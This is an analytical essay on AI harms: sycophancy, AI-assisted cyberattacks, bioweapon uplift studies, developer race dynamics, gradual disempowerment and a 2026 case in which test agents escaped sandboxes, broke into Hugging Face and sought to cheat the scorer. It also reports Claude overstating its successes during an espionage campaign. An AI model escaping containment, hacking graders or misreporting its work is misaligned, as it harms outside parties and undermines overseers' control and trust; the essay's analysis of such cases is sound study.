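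This is good evidence against a race towards ever greater flattery. It is weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because all 102 models raised more points for the user's view than against it. A company that cared only about sales would stop at the amount of flattery customers like best, and Conlon and Schwardmann say their results are consistent with companies doing this. Stopping there would also explain why people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one in one experiment but didn't want extra sycophancy in the other.

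However, the 102 models include some that companies such as Meta and Mistral let anyone download. These companies earn nothing directly when someone uses a downloaded copy, but these models flatter users too. Training on human approval may be enough to produce sycophancy, whatever the business model.

A company could test these explanations by giving a random half of its users a less flattering chatbot for several months. If sycophancy is an unwanted flaw, those users should trust the chatbot more and use it at least as much, and the company should adopt the new version. If they use it less and the company knowingly keeps the flattering version, commercial incentives are also a cause. Internal documents that emerge in the lawsuits could reveal such a choice, as Facebook's did for its ranking system.

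OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, on its free and cheapest plans. Researchers could also send the same messages from accounts with and without advertisements, to see whether the answers become more flattering where attention brings in money. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison would probably miss such a change, because they mostly used the interfaces that companies sell to programmers, which carry no advertisements.

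On present evidence, the training method is a better explanation for chatbots' sycophancy than advertising income. Commercial motives more clearly influenced OpenAI's decision to release the April update, when it treated customers' approval as a reason to overrule its testers.

### What developers were looking for

The developers' researchers had known about sycophancy for years. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023, both led by Anthropic researchers, that found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that training on human feedback contributed to it. In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its published safety assessment of GPT-4o that users might become emotionally reliant on the model.

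That knowledge had little influence on which problems could stop a launch. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did test answers to questions about suicide and health, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. It said that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block future launches.

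If those tests are read as a forecast of who would cause harm through chatbot conversations, the verdict for sycophancy is "wrong culprit". In these cases the user is the person at risk, and the cause is how the company trained and released its product, whether it wanted engagement or made a technical mistake. The harm measured so far is modest, and the most serious harm is still an allegation. The verdict covers only harm to people who confide in chatbots, because hackers and fraudsters who use the same models are the malicious users OpenAI was testing for.

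## Whether the feared attackers were rare, deterred or late

By December 2026 nobody had shown that machine-written propaganda or a forged recording had decided a major election, and there was no known case of an attacker using AI to start an epidemic. People had warned of both for years. Attackers with the skill and the wish to do such things may be rare, precautions may have deterred them, or they may not have acted yet. Planners can spend less on precautions if such attackers are rare, have to maintain that spending if the precautions deter them, and should prepare quickly if the attacks are still to come.

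### Counting attackers

The total number of recorded AI incidents doesn't show whether attackers were rare, because it doesn't separate incidents that had an attacker from those that didn't. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two large collections. The OECD's monitor uses language models to catalogue incidents from the international news and holds more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports, which contributors submitted from news, industry and academic sources. The two collections have similar aims, so the tenfold difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on how people gather incidents.

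The AI Risk Repository divides its entries by intent, but it counts published warnings, not events. If a hundred new frameworks warned of bioterrorism, they could add a hundred intentional risks to the repository without a single attack. Slattery and colleagues classed 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, while the remaining 30% had no clear statement of intent. The intentional share could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how those unclear risks were assigned.

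Google DeepMind's *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to counting attackers. It examined about 200 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common aim, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion. In 21% the aim was to make money from products and services, for example through content farming, and in 18% it was fraud. Most of the people involved used features open to anyone that needed little technical skill.

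Propagandists were therefore the largest group. This finding and the measurements of machine-written web pages can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The 27% amounts to about 54 cases, and a content farm with hundreds of thousands of posts would count as one case at most. A faked politician is also more newsworthy than a page about eggs. The researchers collected only cases of misuse, so their data could not include a chatbot that flatters its users or a feed that makes them angry.

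Newspapers prefer events with a specific date, victim and culprit, such as a deepfake fraud. Suppose that in one year fraudsters use deepfakes to rob 1,000 people, and newspapers report 5% of the cases. Suppose also that chatbots harm a million people a little by flattering them, and newspapers report one case in 100,000. A database built from the news would hold 50 frauds and 10 cases of flattery. Attackers would account for 83% of the entries but 0.1% of the harms. If editors then lost interest in deepfakes and newspapers reported 1% of the frauds, attacks in the database would fall by four-fifths even though the number of frauds had not changed.

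This bias favours visible acts with a known culprit, so it doesn't favour all attackers. An intelligence agency that steals documents without leaving a trace doesn't appear in the news. The collections miss both the most diffuse commercial harms and the most skilful attacks, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

Rowe and colleagues had a language model search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for those about harm from AI. It selected 575,000. Many of the growing complaints involved no obvious attacker, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, or employers adopting AI before it is ready.

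Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the posts include fears as well as experiences. The researchers checked 50 of the selected posts by hand and found that 15 did not describe an AI harm. They treat the posts as early warnings, not as a measure of how common each harm is. Their coding scheme recorded who used the AI and who suffered, but not whether anyone intended the harm.

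So no available count gives a true rate. But attackers in general can't have been rare, because fraudsters and people who make fake nudes have harmed large numbers of victims. Early warnings often described attackers with a staff, a budget and a large political or murderous aim, and those are rare, at least in the public record.

### When a good warning looks wrong

Many people use the term "prevention paradox" for a warning that looks false because people heeded it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose instead used it for a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.

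The best-known example is the millennium bug. Before 1 January 2000, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. They pointed out that countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries ran much of the same software, which others had already fixed.

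The paradox is easy to abuse, since anyone whose forecast fails can say that the forecast prevented the harm. To make that claim credible, they should show that the precaution could have stopped the feared attackers and check whether the harm was worse where nobody took the precaution.

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 could not have stopped a determined propagandist for long. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing, and anyone with that much money and some expertise, including a state propaganda agency, could have done the same. OpenAI published the original that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay could have prevented only misuse in the roughly six months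 before the replica appeared. Even then, it could have prevented only misuse that required the largest model, since smaller versions were already available.

The feared wave of propaganda did not follow OpenAI's release of the full model in November 2019 either. That suggests the model was not useful enough to propagandists, rather than that OpenAI had deterred them. The delay may have had other benefits that a count of GPT-2 abuses would not show: it gave researchers some time to work on detecting machine-written text, and it set an example of considering misuse before a release.

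OpenAI kept control of GPT-3 for longer, and its staff stopped hundreds of abusers. But in July 2022 an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. BLOOM was difficult to run, but smaller and better models followed within about a year. Deterrence may partly explain why little harm was visible before then, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of any visible effect on elections in 2024.

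A broader test would use the difference between guarded models, which a company runs and monitors, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards or monitoring. Suppose a new open-weight model catches up with the best guarded one. If safeguards had been deterring attackers, attacks should increase soon afterwards. If few people wanted to attack, little should change. If attackers had been waiting for better tools, attacks should increase when those tools become available, whether or not the underlying model has safeguards.

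A simple comparison of attack rates on guarded and open-weight models could make safeguards look more effective than they are, because attackers refused by one model can switch to another. Suppose investigators trace 100 attacks to a guarded model with 100 million users, and 50 to an open-weight model with 10 million. The open-weight model has five times as many attacks per user. But if 40 of those 50 attackers switched after the guarded model refused to help, the safeguards moved 40 attacks without preventing any. Investigators need to know how the total number of attacks changes over time, and they can't directly count the attackers who gave up.

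### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 report on malicious use identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described one in detail. A group that the company believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also overstated its successes to the people directing it. Three months earlier, the company had reported that a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations.

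These are Anthropic's own accounts, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little about the espionage for others to check. The espionage case also complicates the argument about deterrence. The model's safeguards did not prevent the attacks, but Anthropic was monitoring the model, so it could close the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had used an open-weight model, the public might never have heard about the attacks.

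For much of 2026, officials expected a surge in cyberattacks that they had not yet seen. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of weaknesses being found.

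Three weeks later, three officials wrote in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So the rise probably began around the time observers were reporting that they could not see one. Anyone who scored the forecast in September would have marked it unfulfilled and had to revise that verdict two months later.

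The NCSC gave no count of AI-assisted attacks. An increase in them would not necessarily mean more attacks in total, because hackers who would have attacked anyway may have switched to AI tools.

Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The commission released preliminary totals for the first time in autumn 2026. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) describe these totals, and the daily averages below are calculated from their numbers.

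| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| September 2026 alone | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The rate of reports had already doubled before October, and in the first half of October it was about five times September's. Of those 830 incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each and four affected more than 10 million.

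One attack can lead to many reports. If hackers break into a cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to file one. About 670 of the 830 reports would have to be repeats like these for October to have been no busier than September. That would be a lot of repetition, but the published totals don't rule it out. The dates also reflect when companies discovered the leaks, so some of the attacks may have happened earlier.

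The role of AI is less certain still. Nippon.com reports that AI is believed to have helped with many of the breaches, but the totals do not count those separately. The commission's figure of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once, but it also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion but is less precise. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Reuters surveyed 16 security companies and found that breaches had increased by 30% to 100%, which the companies blamed on AI. One of them, the Israeli firm Sygnia, reached its limit when an Asian client reported a breach on 29 October, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims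 Journal, 2026). Security companies don't profit from turning customers away, so their claim that they were overwhelmed is fairly credible. They may be less reliable about the cause, because they profit from alarm about hacking. Kobie also reports that the British prime minister said hackers had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the culprits or announce any arrests. The American agency that protects civilian government networks said only that it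 had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

Some disruption that looked like hacking had other causes. Skinner reports that American officials attributed most of that autumn's widespread outages to technical problems. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, adds that some appear to have come from the rush to fix weaknesses that AI had found. Anyone who counted those outages as attacks would blame hackers for damage that defenders seem to have partly caused.

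This evidence makes it likely that people used AI in many more attacks in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. It is less clear how many of the additional break-ins would have happened without AI, or what share criminals and governments each committed. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI had warned that both were using the same attack software. All these warnings concern people who chose to attack, which is a separate problem from the intrusions that AI agents carried out during developers' own tests in 2026, without a malicious user.

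### Why the attacks came when they did

The autumn surge partly provides the test with open-weight models. The NCSC said that attackers were combining specialised software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that his company was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Johnson quotes him saying that some of them use older open models, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome".

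These weaker models were already old when the surge began, so their lack of effective safeguards can't explain its timing. If safeguards on the leading models had been the main obstacle, attackers should have turned to the weaker ones when they came out. The specialised software is a more likely explanation, because it guides a model through a long task and lets even an older model do work it would otherwise do badly. This matches Jack Clark's observation about simple interfaces for text and image models. The evidence suggests that the attackers were more likely late than deterred.

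Safeguards may still have reduced the number of attacks. Customers of illegal resellers are willing to break the law to use commercial models, which suggests that these models remain attractive and that getting access takes some effort. But a hacker may also choose an open model because it is cheap, regardless of its safeguards. To separate these motives, investigators would need to know which models attackers tried first and whether they left because of refusals or price.

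### Studies of help with biological weapons

The cyberattacks are a reason not to treat a few quiet years as proof that attackers are rare, but they don't show that biological attacks will follow. A hacker can fail thousands of times with little consequence and try again the same day, whereas making a pathogen takes practical work that is slow, hard to automate and dangerous to the person doing it.

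Controlled studies published in 2026 found that the benefit of using language models differed greatly between computer work and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little training in biology on written and computer-based problems. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

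In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the trial whose results forecasters had tried to predict, giving 153 novices several weeks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers' best estimate from the pooled results was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from moderately less likely to well over twice as likely.

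Both studies can be right. A language model can supply facts and explain a procedure, but a novice also needs manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and the models in it are more than a year old.

Deterrence may also have played a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A filter may already have discouraged someone who would otherwise have continued. The developer would see a refused request but couldn't tell whether the user was an attacker, a student or a novelist.

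Comparing guarded and open-weight models won't soon show whether the attackers were rare, deterred or late, because a few years without an attack are weak evidence about a rare event. Suppose open-weight models had raised the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, the increase in the estimate discussed earlier. The chance of three years without such an epidemic would have fallen only from 99.6% to 97.0%. Hackers attack often enough for investigators to notice a change within weeks, but noticing a change in biological attacks this way could take a century or more.

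For now, rarity is the best-supported explanation, because very few people attempted such attacks even before AI developers had any safeguards. But attempts may have been rare partly because few people had the skill, and that could change. The evidence does not show whether AI has already increased the number of people who are both able and willing to attack.

### Matching the explanations to the threats

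All three explanations assume that an attack would have worked if somebody had carried it out, which is doubtful for propaganda and election forgeries. Propagandists were not rare in DeepMind's collection of cases, governments from several countries adopted language models, and open-weight models gave them a way around company safeguards. They began using the models fairly promptly, with little detectable effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that producing a message was never the hard part of persuading voters, fits this record better than rarity, deterrence or delay.

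Deterrence helps explain part of it. Domestic political consultants are identifiable and have assets and reputations to lose, and creators interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* said they avoided deception partly for fear of legal trouble. The heavy fine for the fake Biden calls may also have discouraged imitators, though a foreign agency has much less reason to fear an American fine. Any deterrence in these cases came from the law rather than from safeguards on a model.

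Effective AI propaganda may also just be late. The best public evidence on cyberattacks showed little sign of a surge until November 2026, and a successful influence operation is much harder to notice than a leak of customer records. But without a deadline, anyone can defend a failed forecast by saying the event is delayed. A forecaster who still expects effective AI propaganda should say what it would look like and by when it should have appeared.

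Delay fits the cyberattacks best. The table compares what Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018 with the attacks of autumn 2026.

| Expectation in 2018 | Record by December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI would expand existing attacks by saving labour | The NCSC found attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent | Yes |
| AI would introduce new kinds of attack | The NCSC found no new weaknesses among those exploited | Not in these attacks |
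| Attacks would become more finely targeted | The software tends to try everything, which makes it easy to notice | Mostly no |
| Attackers would become harder to identify | Analysts told Johnson that custom-made software hides who wrote it | Yes |
| Attacks would use technology plausible within five years, or by early 2023 | The first major espionage case was in 2025 and the marked rise came in 2026 | Late |

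Brundage and colleagues were right but late, if their five-year limit counts as a deadline. That reading is slightly unfair, because the limit applied to the technology they considered, and they did not promise that attacks would arrive by a certain date. Their main prediction, that cheaper labour would expand existing threats, has held up well. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

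The culprit was easy to predict, however, because people who break into computers are attackers by definition, so an advertising market or subscription business could not have been the main culprit instead. The report's achievement was foreseeing that AI would let them attack far more often. That supports its forecasts for digital security, one of its three domains, but not those about propaganda, armed robots or drone swarms.

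Even in digital security, attackers are only part of the explanation. The NCSC said that its ordinary advice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen, and Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long. Organisations have an ordinary incentive to put off repairs, which cost money and interrupt work, while much of the loss from a leak falls on customers, who had no say in the decision. AI has made that delay more dangerous, because software can now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

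## How competition and profit could lead to a catastrophe

A company that delays a software fix may lose its customers' records, but it can usually recover. Some researchers argue that equally ordinary decisions about AI could kill as many people as a pandemic, or make humanity permanently lose control of its own affairs, without anyone wanting either. If they are right, the tail-risk argument applies to businesses as well as terrorists.

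Competing developers might shorten their tests and weaken their safeguards, which would make an accident, a misaligned system or an attack more likely. Or people might hand work and authority to AI systems through many reasonable decisions, and later find that they can't take control back. More thorough testing would reduce the risk from hasty releases, but a gradual handover could happen even if every system passed its tests.

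### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are building rival models, and each can either test its model thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it wins customers and earns 4, while the careful firm earns 1. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each earns 2.

| One firm's choice | Earnings if the rival tests | Earnings if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 3 | 1 |
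| Rush | 4 | 2 |
| Rush and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a firm that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms rush and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested.

A penalty of 2 makes testing better by 1 whatever the rival does. Both firms then test, earn 3 each and never pay the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if firms that rushed were always caught. But if a regulator caught only 40% of them, a penalty of 2 would cost a firm that rushed 0.8 on average, and rushing would again be more profitable than testing. To deter rushing, the penalty would then have to exceed 2.5.

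The table covers only the two firms. If a rushed model also did 50 units of damage to the public (an externality), the firms would make the same choice. The table also omits what a disaster would cost the firm that caused it. Suppose a rushed model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A firm that could lose more than 100 would test, because its expected loss would exceed the 1 it gains by rushing. But a firm worth 60 can't lose more than 60, however many people it injures. Its expected loss is at most 0.6, so it rushes.

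Real firms also compete more than once. Suppose each firm tests until its rival rushes, and then always rushes. A firm that keeps testing earns 3 a round, while one that rushes earns 4 once and 2 a round after that. If *p* is the chance of another round, testing is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *p*) and rushing is worth 4 + 2*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Testing is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. Firms could therefore stay careful without a regulator, as long as they can see how carefully their rivals test and expect the competition to continue. A firm that thinks the next model will decide the race has less reason to keep testing.

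The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm earns 4 by rushing alone. If customers distrusted hasty products and that firm earned only 2.5, each firm would prefer to test as long as its rival did, and would rush only if it expected the rival to rush. Evidence of each other's caution would then help firms more than punishment would. Askell and colleagues accordingly recommend building trust between developers and reducing what a careful firm loses if a rival cheats.

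*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. So it may be safer for firms to reveal how carefully they test their systems than how capable those systems are.

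### Giving up control one decision at a time

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that machine learning works best on measurable goals. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because discouraging victims from complaining also reduces the reports. Governments and companies adopt such systems because the early results are good. When a measure stops matching the real goal, people add rules and better measures. These repairs work for a while, but the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for anyone to judge. People then try to correct it using information that the systems have learned to make persuasive, and there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

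Christiano also describes a more abrupt catastrophe. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain it. Organisations come to depend on these systems. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes widespread strain, some of the systems stop cooperating, and the failures spread faster than people can contain them. In this version the systems themselves are at fault, but ordinary demand for useful software gives them their power.

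Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is a story about competing companies that buy software to help managers make profitable decisions. The software works so well that it replaces the managers and eventually the chief executives. Firms that keep people in charge are slower and lose business. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, robots and electricity, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. Their dealings become too fast and complex for regulators or boards to follow. The firms eventually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. The story is a clear example of structural risk because removing one firm would change little, since a competitor would take its place.

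*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each institution loses a reason to care what people want. For example, a general strike would soon force a government to negotiate if taxes on wages supplied 70% of its income, but the government could wait if they supplied only 5%.

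Normally, people can use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that restrains companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this might fail if people lose influence over several institutions at once. Companies that have replaced their workers could lobby the government, while voters get their news and advice from AI systems that the same companies run. This loss of influence could become permanent even if no AI system ever sought power.

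### Why people might still stop it

A process that takes years gives people time to notice it, but noticing helps only if someone can still act and can bear the consequences of acting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. So some of the people building AI had noticed the danger before any catastrophe. But *Pacing the Frontier* also says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

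Another objection is that firms and states also want to survive. Shareholders need breathable air as well as profits. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Critch: AI systems that really served a company's owners would help them avoid such an outcome. Critch's defenders can answer that a firm that refuses to automate may go bankrupt long before the air runs out. In the two-firm game, both firms would rather earn 3 than 2, but they still end up with 2. This answer is weaker for governments, which can use police and courts to restrain all the firms in a country at once. A government might still hesitate if it feared that a foreign rival would go ahead.

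Some of the most important steps in these arguments are also asserted without support. Critch describes automated companies that can do without people, but he doesn't show why owners and governments would lose the power to switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues are right that being needed gives people influence, but people can also have it for other reasons. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions who no longer work, and Norway stayed democratic after oil made its government rich. Pensioners can vote, though, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so neither case shows what would happen if nearly everyone's work lost its value.

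An account with many steps can sound more probable than it is. If a catastrophe needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Nobody has measured the actual chances. The early steps are the most believable, because firms already have reasons to automate and rivals to keep up with. The claim that people could not reverse the process later has much less evidence.

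### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in 2026 provide better evidence about hasty development. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in "sandboxes", isolated computers meant to keep AI agents off the internet and apart from one another. Without instructions from any user to do so, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

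The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack, looking for a way to cheat on the test. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

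The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many of them already had the answer they needed, but believed the scorer would reject it because they had obtained it improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained it.

OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report and set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the company's safeguards. The investigators also had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Their account is still more independent than OpenAI's, and the two agree on the main events.

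The agents did limited damage to outsiders. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable", that the company puts growth and rapid development before safety, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case has yet to be tried. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson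 replied that the state seems to be singling out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The lawsuit is an example of a possible penalty for rushing. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus court orders, repayments and any profits from the alleged conduct. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, about what METR estimates its investigation used in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. A fine of that size would hardly change a large developer's choices. However, the court could count violations differently, and the orders or the loss of profits could cost far more.

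### Commercial pressure, error or the agents' aims

The case for blaming the agents' aims starts with their training. OpenAI found that one agent, which was supposed to recreate a program, had broken into the testing software, copied the original and received a high reward. Agents tried to probe hidden files and system settings more often as that training continued. They also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

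Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, which fits the definition of misalignment given earlier. Others refused to take part. The attack also resembles Christiano's measurement problem on a small scale, because training had rewarded passing scores that agents got by cheating. It is weaker evidence for the influence-seeking systems he describes, since the agents mostly sought access as a way to pass the test.

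The attack got so far because of human error. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

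The evidence for commercial pressure is less direct. OpenAI says it used weaker safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a reasonable purpose for a test, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, which can record what a model does without restraining it. Monitoring takes computing power that a company could use for training, and OpenAI now says it is spending significantly more on monitoring. The company may have saved money or time by not monitoring these tests, or its staff may have misjudged the danger.

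Internal documents could help distinguish between these explanations. If they showed that a manager had refused a request for monitoring because a rival was about to release a model, California's account would be much stronger. If they showed that nobody had thought of monitoring, error would be the better explanation.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. That makes it less likely that one company's unusual carelessness explains the whole problem. Competition could have led several companies to the same result, but so could similar training methods.

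The best explanation from the public evidence is that the agents attacked because of their training and that nobody stopped them because of human error. Commercial pressure may have caused some of the errors, but that remains an allegation. The break-in was also not a structural harm in the strict sense, because OpenAI could probably have prevented it by monitoring its own test. But if commercial pressure did cause the errors, better procedures may not last once a competitor pulls ahead.

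### Pausing alone and setting shared limits

OpenAI slowed down alone twice in 2026, which the simple race game predicts no firm will do. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, it stopped training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost", in a post quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

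The pauses suggest that the company's leaders care about more than profit. But the break-in had also made rushing more expensive. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company that expects lawsuits already faces something like the penalty in the game.

The pauses may also have cost OpenAI less than it implies. Its model Astra was still on hold on 26 August but was out by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was by then so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui also reports that at a staff meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, though agreement might be hard to reach.

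On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

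They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

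Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise without a penalty leaves each of them with the same reason to rush. OpenAI's support for limits doesn't show that it would keep such a promise, because even a firm that would cheat might prefer limits that bind everyone. If developers would rather be careful as long as their rivals are, reliable checks might be enough, but the proposal names nobody to carry them out.

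Shared limits could also have drawbacks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman acknowledge that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A limit that the leading companies design might protect them from newcomers, so outsiders have reason to examine its terms closely.

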